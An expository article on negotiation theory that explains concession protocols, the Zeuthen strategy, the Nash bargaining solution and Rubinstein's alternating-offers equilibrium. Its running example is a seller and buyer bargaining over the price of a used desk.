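# Stepwise concession in negotiation: protocols, step sizes and how fast to lower demands

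## What does a negotiator decide when conceding step by step?

Negotiation is a way for two or more parties to reach a joint decision when none of them can impose one. Often each party opens by asking for more than it expects to get, then gives ground in small steps called concessions. Economists have studied this process since the 1930s, mainly to predict where it ends. Computer scientists began to study it seriously in the 1990s, when they wanted programs owned by different people or firms to make deals with one another. A program needs an explicit rule for every offer it makes, so they had to spell out choices that people make by intuition. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, worked from British Telecom's procedure for quoting the price of a customer's network. In their model, software agents for the sales, customer service, design,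 legal and survey departments bargain with one another, mostly about time. The customer service agent also bargains with outside firms that vet the customer's credit, and those negotiations cover price, quality, speed and the penalty for breaking the contract.

### One price, two limits

The offer space is the set of all agreements that the parties may propose. For example, a seller will accept $40 or more for a used desk, and a buyer will pay up to $80. If they bargain in whole dollars, the offer space is the 41 prices from $40 to $80. If they could name only $40, $50, $60, $70 or $80, the offer space would be coarse, meaning that it has few offers and they are widely spaced.

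A party's utility, or gain, from an agreement is the agreement's value to that party. In this example, it is the number of dollars by which the price is better than the party's limit. At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 80 − *p*, so a price of $65 is worth $25 to the seller and $15 to the buyer. The two gains add up to $40 at every price, so the dispute is only over how to divide that $40.

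If the talks fail, the parties get the conflict deal, which here means no sale and is worth zero to both. A party's reservation value is what it gets without a deal, and so the least it should accept in a single negotiation. The seller's limit is therefore a price of $40, and the buyer's is $80. Outside offers change these limits. If somebody else offered the seller $50 for the desk, the seller's limit would rise to $50, leaving only $30 of gain to divide.

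An agreement is Pareto optimal when no other agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other. All 41 prices are Pareto optimal, because each extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. The usual standard for choosing among them is the Nash product, which is the product of the two parties' gains over the conflict deal. The agreement with the largest Nash product is the Nash solution. The product is 10 × 30 = 300 at $50, 15 × 25 = 375 at $55 and 20 × 20 = 400 at $60, and it falls at higher prices, so the Nash solution is $60.

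In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived the product of the gains from conditions that do not mention it. The parties should not settle on an agreement when another is better for both. If their positions are symmetric, they should gain equally. If they would choose an agreement from a large set, they should still choose it after some of the rejected options are removed. Nash also treated the scale of each party's utility as arbitrary, so counting the seller's gain in cents must not change which agreement the parties choose.

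The proof starts by rescaling the two utilities so that the agreement with the largest product of gains sits at (1, 1). No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would give a product above the maximum of 1. The available agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose gains never add up to more than 2. The first two conditions leave only (1, 1) as the choice from that larger set, and by the third condition it remains the choice when the extra options are removed.

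The even split at $60 depends on both parties valuing each extra dollar about equally over this range, as Nash noted. If the buyer's utility instead grew only with the square root of the dollars saved, so that the first few dollars mattered most, the product of the two parties' utilities would peak at $67.

Nash's bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. His theory specifies the agreement they should reach but not the steps for reaching it. The agents that Faratin and colleagues had in mind do not know the other side's utilities or constraints, or even whether any agreement is possible. A seller who has never heard the figure $80 cannot work out that $60 is the midpoint, and has to find an acceptable price by making offers and watching the replies.

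That takes time, and delay can hurt the parties in two ways. They may miss the deadline, the last moment at which they can still agree, and get the conflict deal. In an example from the same paper, a video link for a conference is useless once the conference has begun. Delay can also shrink the value of a deal. The discount factor, δ, is the fraction of that value that survives each additional round. With δ = 0.9, a gain of $20 that arrives three rounds late is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × $20, or $14.58. A seller who could get $55 now, a gain of $15, would therefore do slightly worse by holding out three rounds for $60.

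### Public rules and private plans

Endriss (2006), in the lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation*, distinguishes the protocol of a negotiation from the strategies of the parties. The protocol is the public set of rules that determine who may propose what, when the talks end and what the parties have agreed if they do. A strategy is one party's private rule for choosing among the moves the protocol allows. Mohammad (2025), in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, illustrates the difference with a procurement manager who is buying materials from a supplier. A two-day time limit or a ban on changing an offer before the other side has replied would be part of the protocol, while the manager's strategy would cover how to use the knowledge that this supplier rarely moves far from a first offer.

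Most work on stepwise concession uses one of two protocols. Under the monotonic concession protocol, both parties make offers simultaneously in each round. Each must either improve its offer to the other or repeat its last offer, and the talks fail if both repeat. Under the alternating-offers protocol, the parties take turns, and each accepts the last offer or makes a new one. The same strategy can lead to quite different results under the two protocols. A seller who repeats an asking price of $70 risks immediate breakdown under monotonic concession, because the buyer may also repeat an offer in that round. Under alternating offers, repeating the price only uses up a turn.

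### When giving way helps nobody

When the parties negotiate only over price, one receives whatever the other gives up. With a second issue, the two amounts can differ. Suppose the parties must also settle whether the buyer collects the desk today or next week. Waiting costs the seller $3 in storage and the buyer, who needs a desk now, $6. The seller has asked for $70 with collection today and is ready to give up $3.

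| Seller's offer | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $70, collect today | $30 | $10 |
| $70, collect next week | $27 | $4 |
| $67, collect today | $27 | $13 |

The second and third offers cost the seller the same amount, but the second leaves the buyer $6 worse off than before, while the third leaves the buyer $3 better off. A seller who tracks only their own gain cannot tell the two offers apart. The second offer is not Pareto optimal, because the third gives the buyer $9 more at no extra cost to the seller.

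Real negotiators do make such moves. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov call them "unfortunate moves" in *Let's dans! An analytic framework of negotiation dynamics and strategies*. Their example, from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, is a police officers' union bargaining with its city. The two sides disagree about almost everything, but both want the police commissioner fired. If either gives way on that point, both lose. In earlier experiments, both people and a program that chose its concessions without estimating the other side's preferences made unfortunate moves, though the people made fewer.

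Faratin and colleagues cite the same case but are more optimistic. They point out that once the parties notice a shared interest, they can settle that issue immediately and remove it from the agenda. This is sound advice, but parties who keep their preferences private may well not notice what they share, and Hindriks and colleagues cite evidence that people find shared preferences hard to exploit.

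Under the monotonic concession protocol, as Endriss describes it, a new proposal counts as a concession only if the other party prefers it to the proposer's previous one. The receiver can easily check this against its own utility, but the proposer must know something about the receiver's utility before it can concede. A seller knows that buyers prefer lower prices, for example, but may not know which collection date a buyer prefers.

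Negotiating over several issues also creates gains that negotiating over price alone cannot. In an example from Nash, Bill and Jack barter nine small goods without money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, while Bill's book is worth 4 to Jack and 2 to Bill. In the Nash solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him for goods worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him for goods worth 9, a gain of 5. These numbers don't show that Bill did better, because the scales are arbitrary.

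### Five decisions inside "how fast"

A negotiator told to concede slowly or quickly still has most of a strategy to decide. Suppose four sellers of the desk are all asking $60 after ten rounds. Anna opens at $80 and drops $2 every round. Ben opens at $80 and drops $4 every second round. Carla opens at $80, repeats that price for nine rounds and drops $20 in the tenth. Dev opens at $70 and drops $1 every round. The first three concede at the same average speed. But if the buyer has to leave after the fifth round, Anna is asking $70, Ben $72, Carla $80 and Dev $65. A buyer willing to pay up to $70 would then have bought from Anna or Dev, but not from Ben or Carla.

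The four sellers differ first in where they open. A seller who knew the buyer's limit could start at $80, the highest price the buyer would accept. One who doesn't know it might start at $95, and the first $15 of concessions would only bring the price down to $80, where the buyer gains nothing. A seller who opens lower, at $60, gives up every higher price if the protocol forbids taking concessions back.

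A negotiator must then decide who should concede next. The Zeuthen strategy, named after the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, assigns the concession to the party with more to lose from failure, relative to what it would lose by giving in. The next decision is the step size, meaning how much a party gives up in one concession. Carla drops her price by $20 in a single step, so she skips the 19 prices in between, and the buyer might have accepted one of them.

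A negotiator also decides how often to concede, since the rules usually allow it to repeat an offer. Mohammad reports that in some evaluations of programs making alternating offers, more than 75 per cent of offers were repeats. Mohammad attributes this to incentives, because an agent that can waste time without penalty is likely to get more concessions from its partner.

The last decision is where to stop. The seller's limit is $40, but a seller may plan never to go below $55 and accept the risk of losing a deal. A negotiator can also stop by accepting the other side's offer or by walking away. Faratin and colleagues treat these as separate questions for the designer of an agent, alongside the opening offer, the range of acceptable agreements and the counter-offers.

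All five decisions involve the same trade-off. In Endriss's summary, a party that concedes too often or too much may miss the best deal it could have had, and a party that does not concede often enough risks conflict, which is worth zero. The closer the price is to the seller's limit, the more a cut of a given size must raise the chance of a sale to be worthwhile. Suppose the seller is considering whether to lower a final asking price by $1. At $75 the cut reduces the seller's gain from $35 to $34, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a sale by more than about 3 per cent of its present level. At $60 the gain falls from $20 to $19, and the chance must rise by more than about 5 per cent. At $45 the gain falls from $5 to $4, and the chance must rise by more than a quarter. The seller seldom knows how much each cut improves the chance, and much of the research on concession consists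 of ways to estimate this improvement or to do without it.

### From Zeuthen to the competitions

Zeuthen published an account of bargaining by successive concessions in *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare* (1930). Nash proposed a solution without concessions in 1950. In *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi (1956) compared the two theories, along with a third by the British economist John Hicks, and showed that Zeuthen's process ends at Nash's solution. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein brought the sequence of offers into game theory by analysing bargainers who take turns making offers and lose value by waiting.

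*Rules of Encounter* (1994), by the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, brought stepwise concession to software. They imagined designers from rival companies agreeing on public rules before their programs bargained, and asked which rules would leave the programs little reason to manipulate one another. They coined the names "monotonic concession protocol" and "Zeuthen strategy", although Endriss notes that the basic ideas had been around since the 1950s. In 1998, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings dropped the assumption that the parties know each other's preferences and gave agents rules for making offers under private information and time limits.

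Since 2010, researchers have entered their programs in the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). It has helped to produce hundreds of strategies, most of them for alternating offers or close variants. Mohammad considers this lopsided because researchers have put a great deal of ingenuity into strategies with no performance guarantees, but have done little work on whether a better protocol would make that ingenuity unnecessary.

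## Who should concede next, and by how much?

Under the monotonic concession protocol, the buyer and seller of the desk name their prices simultaneously and can start at any price. After that, they can only repeat their offers or improve them for the other side, so a seller who has asked for $76 can drop to $75 or $50 but cannot go back up to $77.

The parties agree when one of them proposes something that the other likes at least as much as its own current proposal. With prices, this happens when the seller's price is no higher than the buyer's. Since the talks fail only when both parties repeat their prices, the seller can keep repeating its price for as long as the buyer keeps raising its offer.

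Because the moves are simultaneous, the prices can cross. Suppose the seller asks $62 and the buyer offers $60, then the seller drops to $58 while the buyer goes up to $61. Each now prefers the other's price. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, settles such cases with a coin toss. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, choose the proposal with the larger Nash product and toss a coin only if the products are equal, so the desk would sell for $61. The language models in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also make simultaneous offers, but they trade at the midpoint, which would be $59.50. Their talks fail only when the rounds run out, so not conceding only uses up a round.

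A finite offer space guarantees that the talks end, because in every round either somebody concedes or the talks fail. If the seller opens at $80 and the buyer at $40, each concession in whole dollars narrows the gap by at least $1, so they must agree or fail within 40 further rounds. If the parties can name any fraction of a dollar, the talks may never end. A seller who drops from $76 to $75.50, then to $75.25, and keeps halving the step can concede forever without reaching $75. The guarantee also assumes that both parties keep answering. Endriss suggests a time limit on each move, after which silence counts as a refusal to concede.

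The rule against taking back concessions can put a negotiator at a disadvantage when values change during the talks. Endriss cites an argument by Winoto and colleagues that a buyer of perishable goods may do well to lower an offer instead of raising it, because the goods lose value to the seller over time.

### The Zeuthen strategy

The protocol leaves each party to decide whether to move. If both wait, they lose the whole deal, and if both move, one of them may have given ground unnecessarily. Zeuthen proposed that each party's willingness to risk conflict should settle the matter:

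Z = (utility of own proposal − utility of the other's proposal) / utility of own proposal

The numerator is what a party would lose by giving in to the other's proposal. The denominator is what it would lose if the talks failed, since the conflict deal is worth zero. When Z is close to 1, giving in is almost as bad as failing, so the party has little reason to do it. When Z is close to 0, a party that holds out is risking a large gain for a small improvement.

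The party with the lower Z concedes next, and if the values are equal, both concede. The concession should be just large enough to make the other party's Z lower, so that the other party has to concede next. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a "minimal sufficient concession".

Suppose the seller is asking $76 and the buyer is offering $48. The ask is worth $36 to the seller and the offer $8, so the seller's Z is 28/36, or 0.78. The offer is worth $32 to the buyer and the ask $4, so the buyer's Z is 28/32, or 0.875. The seller has to concede because its Z is lower. An ask of $72 would only make the two values equal, so the seller drops to $71. The seller's Z is then 0.742 and the buyer's 0.719, so the buyer concedes next.

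From there the asks run 71, 69, 67, 65, 63, 61 and the offers 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60. The seller then comes down to $60 and they agree. These are the first four positions and the last two:

| Ask | Offer | Seller's Z | Buyer's Z | Nash product at the ask | Nash product at the offer | Next to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $76 | $48 | 0.778 | 0.875 | 144 | 256 | Seller |
| $71 | $48 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 279 | 256 | Buyer |
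| $71 | $50 | 0.677 | 0.700 | 279 | 300 | Seller |
| $69 | $50 | 0.655 | 0.633 | 319 | 300 | Buyer |
| $61 | $58 | 0.143 | 0.136 | 399 | 396 | Buyer |
| $61 | $60 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 399 | 400 | Seller |

When the parties are dividing a fixed sum of money, the numerator of Z is the gap between the two prices, so it is the same for both. Under the rule, whoever is claiming more of the $40 therefore has to concede. At the start the seller was claiming $36 and the buyer $32, so the seller had to concede first.

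Neither party therefore gains anything from an extreme opening when both use the strategy. If the seller had opened at $80 against the same $48 offer, the first concession would have been $9 instead of $5, and the ask would still have fallen to $71.

An outside offer helps the party who has it. If the conflict deal is worth something to a party, that value is subtracted from the denominator of the party's Z. When the ask is $71 and the offer is $50, the seller would normally have to concede. But if somebody else has also offered the seller $50, failure leaves the seller no worse off than conceding, so the seller's Z rises to 1 and the buyer has to concede instead. The outside offer also raises the Nash solution from $60 to $65.

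### Why the price ends at the Nash solution

The party whose proposal has the lower Nash product always moves next, as it does in every row of the table. The seller and buyer gain *s*₁ and *b*₁ at the ask, and *s*₂ and *b*₂ at the offer. The seller's Z is 1 − *s*₂/*s*₁ and the buyer's is 1 − *b*₁/*b*₂, so the seller's Z is lower exactly when *s*₂/*s*₁ > *b*₁/*b*₂. Multiplying both sides by *s*₁*b*₂ gives *s*₂*b*₂ > *s*₁*b*₁, so the offer has the higher product.

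A minimal sufficient concession is therefore the smallest one that makes the product of a party's own proposal higher than that of the other party's proposal. The seller went down to $71 rather than $72 because the product at $72 is 256, the same as at the buyer's offer of $48.

The two parties take turns proposing a price with a higher product than the other's, until no higher product is available. As long as the buyer's offer has a product below 400, an ask of $60 is a large enough concession, so the seller never has to ask for less. By the same reasoning, the buyer never has to offer more than $60, so they can meet only at $60.

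This argument assumes that the seller doesn't open below $60 and the buyer doesn't open above it. The full strategy ensures this by having each party start with the agreement it likes best. If the seller opened at $55, the buyer would come up to $55 and the talks would end, with a product of 375.

### Harsanyi's derivation

The rule is plausible, but so are others. The parties could take turns, for example, or each could give up the same number of dollars. Harsanyi tried to show that rational bargainers would have to use Zeuthen's rule, and derived it from four postulates, which Endriss sets out as follows:

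- **Symmetry:** the two parties follow identical strategies.
- **Perfect information:** each can correctly estimate the chance that the other will definitely reject a given proposal.
- **Monotonicity:** a party does not become less likely to refuse when giving in would cost it more.
- **Expected utility:** a party concedes if and only if conceding gives it a higher expected utility than holding out.

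The seller is asking $76 and the buyer is offering $48. Accepting the offer guarantees the seller a gain of $8. Holding out brings $36 if the buyer gives in, and nothing if the buyer refuses for good. If *q* is the chance that the buyer refuses, holding out is worth (1 − *q*) × $36, which is more than $8 as long as *q* is below 28/36. That fraction is the seller's Z, the highest chance of refusal at which holding out is worth at least as much as accepting. Z is 78 per cent for the seller and 87.5 per cent for the buyer.

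The next step is to find a probability of refusal for each side that is a best response to the other's. In one solution, the buyer is certain to refuse and the seller is certain to give in. In another, the roles are reversed. In a third, the seller refuses with probability 0.875 and the buyer with probability 0.78, which leaves each indifferent between refusing and giving in.

By symmetry, the same function of the two Z values must determine both parties' behaviour. Monotonicity rules out having the party with the higher Z concede, because a seller who was holding out might then concede after the loss from conceding had grown. The balanced case also conflicts with the idea behind monotonicity, since each party's chance of refusing would depend only on the other's Z. This leaves Zeuthen's rule. Endriss notes that the result that both parties concede when their Z values are equal requires extending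 the expected-utility postulate to cover simultaneous concessions.

Endriss notes that Harsanyi assumed the seller gets exactly $8 by accepting the offer of $48. But the buyer might accept the ask of $76 at the same moment, and a coin toss would then decide between the two prices. Allowing for this lowers the chance of refusal that each party can tolerate, from 0.78 to 0.64 for the seller and from 0.875 to 0.78 for the buyer. The seller still concedes, because the adjustment never changes which party has the lower figure.

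There is a larger gap between the calculation and the strategy. The calculation compares holding out with giving in completely, at $48, but in the actual run the seller gives up only $5 and keeps bargaining. The derivation shows which side would yield if the current proposals were final, and the strategy has that side make a small concession instead.

The perfect-information postulate is also demanding. In Harsanyi's result, unless the two Z values are equal, one party is certain to give in and the other to refuse, so estimating these chances correctly means knowing in advance what the other party will do. If each party instead thinks the other has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, which is below both 0.78 and 0.875, both hold out and lose a deal worth $40 between them.

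Harsanyi took the problem further in a December 1957 paper on bargaining in ignorance of the opponent's utility function. According to Fontaine (2010), the focus of his work shifted between the 1950s and the mid-1960s from what social scientists do not know about the people they study to what those people do not know about each other.

In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling attacked the symmetry postulate in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*. Harsanyi had defended it by arguing that a rational bargainer would not expect a rational opponent to concede more than the bargainer would in similar conditions. Schelling replied with an example in which two players may divide $100 if they agree on how to do it. Both expect one of them to get $80 and the other $20, each knows that the other expects this, and they readily agree to it. Schelling could find no mistake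 in the reasoning of the player who takes $20, since it would be a mistake to demand $50 from someone who confidently expects $80.

Schelling argued that two people can converge on such a split by using whatever clue they share, even though there are 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the nearest cent that leave both with something. When he asked people to try to name the same positive number without communicating, 40 per cent chose the same one. An equal split is an obvious clue, but there are others. If similar desks usually sell for $55, the buyer and seller may both expect $55, even if they know that $60 would divide the gain equally.

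Schelling also doubted that real bargainers have the same moves available. For example, they might meet in a room with a turnstile that lets people leave but not return, where a player's last offer stands after they have gone. A buyer who offers $48 and walks out then forces the seller to choose between $48 and no sale, whatever their Z values were.

I find Schelling's case persuasive as a point about people.

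Symmetry is easier to defend for software, because the designers can agree in advance that their programs will follow the same rule. But they would still need a reason to keep to the agreement, because when one more concession by either party would complete the deal, each does better if the other makes it.

### When the other side's limit is a guess

To compute the buyer's Z, the seller has to know how much the buyer gains at each price. Suppose the seller wrongly believes that the buyer would pay up to $100. With an ask of $76 and an offer of $48, the seller calculates that the buyer would gain $24 at the ask and $52 at the offer, which makes the buyer's Z 28/52, or 0.54. Since the seller's own Z is 0.78, the seller waits for the buyer to move. The buyer, who knows both limits, calculates that the seller has the lower Z and also waits. The talks fail in that round because neither side concedes,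 even though both followed the strategy.

A guess that is too low costs the seller money instead. If the seller believes the buyer's limit is $77, the smallest sufficient concession appears to be a drop to $68, which is $3 further than necessary.

With several issues, the parties need this knowledge even to make a proposal that the protocol allows. Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied two postal workers who can exchange letters before setting out on their rounds. A deal's utility to each worker is the walking distance it saves them. The protocol restricts them to deals that are Pareto optimal and leave neither worse off than delivering their own letters. Among these deals, any concession by one worker benefits the other. But a worker must know which letters the other has to deliver to identify these deals.

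Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy is an extra phase before the bargaining in which both workers announce their letters, but this gives the workers a reason to lie. Their later paper, *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, applies the same remedy to cases where the parties know each other's goals but not how much those goals matter. For example, when two cars approach an intersection, each driver can see from the other's lane where the other is heading, but not how urgent the trip is. The paper compares a strict and a tolerant way of using the drivers' declarations. The strict one was more stable, meaning it gave the parties less reason to depart from the recommended strategy, and the tolerant one produced more efficient agreements.

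The strategy works best when the parties know each other's utilities, but then they can calculate the Nash solution directly and need not approach it step by step. According to Mohammad, apart from strategies for alternating offers, recent research has concentrated on mechanisms that rely on a trusted third party.

### Conceding to a group

Some agreements need more than two parties. Endriss describes three agents in a circle, each holding its second-favourite of three items. Each agent's left-hand neighbour holds its favourite, and its right-hand neighbour holds its least favourite. No two agents can make a swap that both would accept, but if all three pass their items to the right at the same time, each gets its favourite.

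The monotonic concession protocol extends easily to such groups, except that a concession is harder to define, because a new proposal may please one member and disappoint another. Endriss compares seven definitions. The last column of the table shows whether the other parties can detect a false concession from their own utilities.

| Concession | The new proposal must | Are the talks sure to end? | Can somebody always concede? | Can the others check it? |
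|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | be better for every other party | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak | be better for at least one other party | No | Yes | If they report their gains |
| Pareto | be better for at least one other party and worse for none | Yes | No | If they report their gains |
| Utilitarian | raise the sum of the others' utilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | raise the lowest utility among the others | Yes | No | No |
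| Nash | raise the product of the others' utilities | Yes | Only if every agreement is worth more than zero to everyone | No |
| Egocentric | be worse for the party making it | Yes | Yes | No |

Six of the definitions guarantee that the negotiation ends, for the same reason as in the two-party case. Each concession moves a party's proposal up a fixed ranking, such as the sum of the others' utilities, and a finite offer space allows only finitely many such moves. Weak concessions have no such ranking, so a party can alternate forever between two proposals that different opponents prefer, and every switch counts as a concession.

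A deadlock arises when the parties have not agreed and none of them can make a legal concession, even if they are willing to. Suppose four colleagues must meet on Monday or Tuesday. Two propose Monday and two propose Tuesday, and each values the preferred day at 2 and the other day at 1. If a colleague switches from Monday to Tuesday, the two Tuesday supporters are better off but the other Monday supporter is worse off, so the switch is neither a strong nor a Pareto concession. It is not an egalitarian concession either, because the lowest utility among the other three is 1 on both days. It is a utilitarian concession, because the sum of their utilities rises from 4 to 5, and a Nash concession, because the product rises from 2 to 4. If the less preferred day were worth 0, both products would be 0 and the Nash definition would also produce a deadlock.

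Utilitarian concessions can never produce a deadlock. Take the current proposal with the largest total utility for the group. If the group has not agreed on it, somebody prefers their own proposal. If that person switches to the one with the largest total, they lose utility but the total does not fall, so the others' combined utility must rise, as a utilitarian concession requires.

Endriss considers deadlock arguably worse than talks that never end. A designer can fix endless talks by tightening the definition of a concession, but can fix deadlock only by loosening it. Wooldridge and colleagues required concessions to be both utilitarian and Pareto, ran into deadlocks, and proposed letting the parties backtrack. Endriss doubts that a protocol with backtracking is still a monotonic concession protocol.

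The utilitarian and egocentric definitions are the only ones in the table that guarantee, without any condition on utilities, that the negotiation ends and that a concession is possible. However, the other parties cannot check whether a move meets either definition. The egocentric definition also allows useless moves. For example, if the desk seller switches from $70 with collection today to $70 with collection next week, this counts as an egocentric concession even though both seller and buyer are worse off.

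Once the group has settled on a definition, its members still need a way to choose who concedes next. Choosing the size of the concession is easier. Endriss recommends that the party make the legal concession that gives up the least. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) uses a similar rule to regroup the modules of a computer program, making larger sacrifices only when no smaller one remains. At each step, the protocol considers moving single modules to other groups. With 113 modules and ten groups, it would have at most 1,017 moves to consider, compared with about 10¹¹³ ways to arrange all the modules. For a real system with 113 modules, a step took 1.24 seconds on average on a standard desktop computer.

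Choosing who moves is harder, because Zeuthen's rule does not carry over neatly. One extension computes each party's Z from the proposal it likes least. Endriss gives an example in which this fails:

| | First party's proposal | Second party's proposal | Third party's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the first party | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Utility to the second party | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Utility to the third party | 9 | 5 | 10 |

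The first party would lose at most 2 out of 10 by giving in, so its Z is 0.2, while the other two have a Z of 0.5. The first party must therefore concede, but switching to either of the other proposals would not raise its Z or change anyone else's, so it would still be the one who has to move. Its original proposal was also the best compromise of the three, with a product of 810 against 400 for each of the others. With two parties, the one with the lower Z always has the proposal with the lower product, but this can fail with three.

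Another extension has the party whose proposal has the lowest product of utilities concede. This can also miss the best agreement, because a proposal with a low product may still be acceptable to everyone. In Endriss's example, all three parties accept a proposal with a product of 45 while two proposals with products of 80 are on the table. Endriss notes that the example is somewhat unrealistic, since two of the parties did not open with their favourite agreements. Another possible rule uses the sum of the products of utilities for every pair of parties, but Endriss leaves its properties as an open question.

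## Would rational bargainers concede gradually at all?

With openings of $76 and $48, the desk's seller and buyer make 13 concessions between them under the Zeuthen strategy before agreeing on $60. If each concession takes a round and δ is 0.9, the $20 each gains at the end is worth only about $5 at the start. Two people who could foresee this would agree on $60 immediately and each keep the full $20. Zeuthen's rule ignores this loss from delay, but Rubinstein's 1982 model includes it, and in that model neither bargainer makes any concessions.

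### Rubinstein's equilibrium

The seller and buyer take turns making offers. They can name any fraction of a dollar, because restricting offers to multiples of a smallest money unit can change the result. Earlier offers are not binding, there is no last round, and each party knows the other's limit and discount factor.

Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, shows that any split can be an equilibrium in the loose sense that neither party gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose the seller always asks $50 because the buyer has vowed to refuse anything higher. The vow is not credible, because if the seller asked $51, the buyer would gain $29 by accepting, while refusing would bring $30 a round later, which is worth only $27 now. Rubinstein therefore required each strategy to be the best choice at every point in the talks, including points the parties never expect to reach, which game theorists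 call a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Let *x* be the gain of whoever is proposing. A party that refuses becomes the proposer one round later, so refusing is worth δ*x*. The proposer offers exactly that much and keeps the rest:

*x* = 40 − δ*x*, so *x* = 40/(1 + δ)

The proposer gets a share of 1/(1 + δ) and the responder gets δ/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, these shares are worth $21.05 and $18.95. The seller asks $61.05 and the buyer accepts. If the buyer refused, they could get the desk for $58.95 in the next round, but the $21.05 gain would be worth only $18.95 now.

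This calculation assumes that a proposer always gets the same amount. A proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) reproduce in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, does not need that assumption. Let *M* be the most that a proposer could get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and *m* the least. A responder can refuse and get at least *m* in the next round, so *M* is at most 40 − 0.9*m*. A responder will also accept anything above 0.9*M*, so *m* is at least 40 − 0.9*M*. Combining the two gives *M* ≤ 4 + 0.81*M*, so *M* is at most $21.05. The same substitution shows that *m* is at least $21.05, so a proposer gets $21.05 in every such equilibrium.

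Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that the penalty for toughness rises abruptly in this model. The buyer agrees if the seller asks for up to $61.05 but refuses if the seller asks for one cent more. The seller has no reason to start higher and come down, because each refusal wastes a tenth of the remaining value.

### Patience and the Nash solution

The proposer's advantage of $2.10 exists because the other party has to wait a whole round to reply. Shorter rounds lose less value. At δ = 0.99 the gains are $20.10 and $19.90, and as the length of a round approaches zero, the price approaches $60, the Nash solution.

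Each party gains δ times as much when responding as when proposing. The seller's price and the buyer's price therefore have the same Nash product, which is 0.9 × 21.05², or about 399, when δ = 0.9. Shorter rounds bring the two prices closer together, and because their products are equal, they can only meet where the product is highest.

If the parties differ in patience, the proposer's share is (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's discount factor and δ₂ the responder's. A seller with a factor of 0.9 who proposes first to a buyer with 0.8 gets $28.57. If the factors are reversed, the seller gets only $14.29. As rounds become shorter, the advantage of going first disappears, but the advantage of patience remains. With the original factors, the buyer loses value about 2.1 times as fast as the seller, so the seller's share approaches about 2.1 times the buyer's, or $27.17 against $12.83.

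The same calculation works for parties who don't mind waiting but fear that the talks will collapse. A 10 per cent chance that any refusal ends the talks has the same effect as δ = 0.9. Whether the parties are impatient or fear collapse matters when the seller has an outside offer of $50. As Binmore and colleagues explain, the offer doesn't help a seller who is free to leave after refusing a price, because the buyer knows that staying is worth more to the seller than the $10 gain from leaving. But if an accident could end the talks and leave the seller with the $50 offer, the price moves towards $65, as it does under the Zeuthen strategy.

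### A fixed last round

The economist Ingolf Ståhl had studied alternating offers before Rubinstein, mostly with a known last round. The parties can then work backwards from that round. In the last round, the other party gets nothing by refusing, so the proposer takes all $40. One round earlier, the proposer has to leave the other party 0.9 × $40 = $36 and keeps $4. One round before that, the proposer has to leave only 0.9 × $4 = $3.60 and keeps $36.40.

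| Rounds available | First proposer's gain | Other party's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.00 | $0.00 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $36.00 |
| 3 | $36.40 | $3.60 |
| 4 | $7.24 | $32.76 |
| 10 | $13.71 | $26.29 |
| 11 | $27.66 | $12.34 |
| 20 | $18.49 | $21.51 |
| 21 | $23.36 | $16.64 |
| No limit | $21.05 | $18.95 |

When there are few rounds, the party with the last word takes most of the gain. With more rounds, this advantage shrinks and the split converges to Rubinstein's. The responder accepts the first offer in every row, so the deadline affects the price but not when the parties agree.

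Real talks often run up to the deadline. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) offers an explanation, using a model where only two agreements are possible and the parties cannot compensate each other with money. A bargainer who has lost track of time may sensibly reject the final offer, thinking that more offers could follow. The other party, knowing this, gives way shortly before the deadline to save the deal. The forgetful party therefore has a reason to turn down poor offers and wait.

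### Why there is nothing to concede

The bargainers in Zeuthen's model and Rubinstein's reach almost the same price by different reasoning. In Zeuthen's model, they consider only the current proposals and compare what each side would lose if the talks broke down. Rubinstein's bargainers weigh agreeing now against agreeing later, anticipating how the rest of the negotiation would go.

Parties who look ahead make no concessions in Zeuthen's account either. Binmore and colleagues describe a compressed version, due to Harsanyi, in which each party makes one demand and has one chance to give way if the demands conflict. If both expect Zeuthen's rule to decide who gives way, both open at $60. A similar motive leads to an equal split in Rasmusen's model, where each party chooses how tough to be. Toughness brings a larger share but makes breakdown more likely, so the party with the larger share has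 more to lose and less reason to be tough. In one example, the parties divide the gain equally but have a 50 per cent chance of losing it. Rasmusen also shows that making the risk of breakdown rise more steeply with toughness can reduce this chance to as little as one likes.

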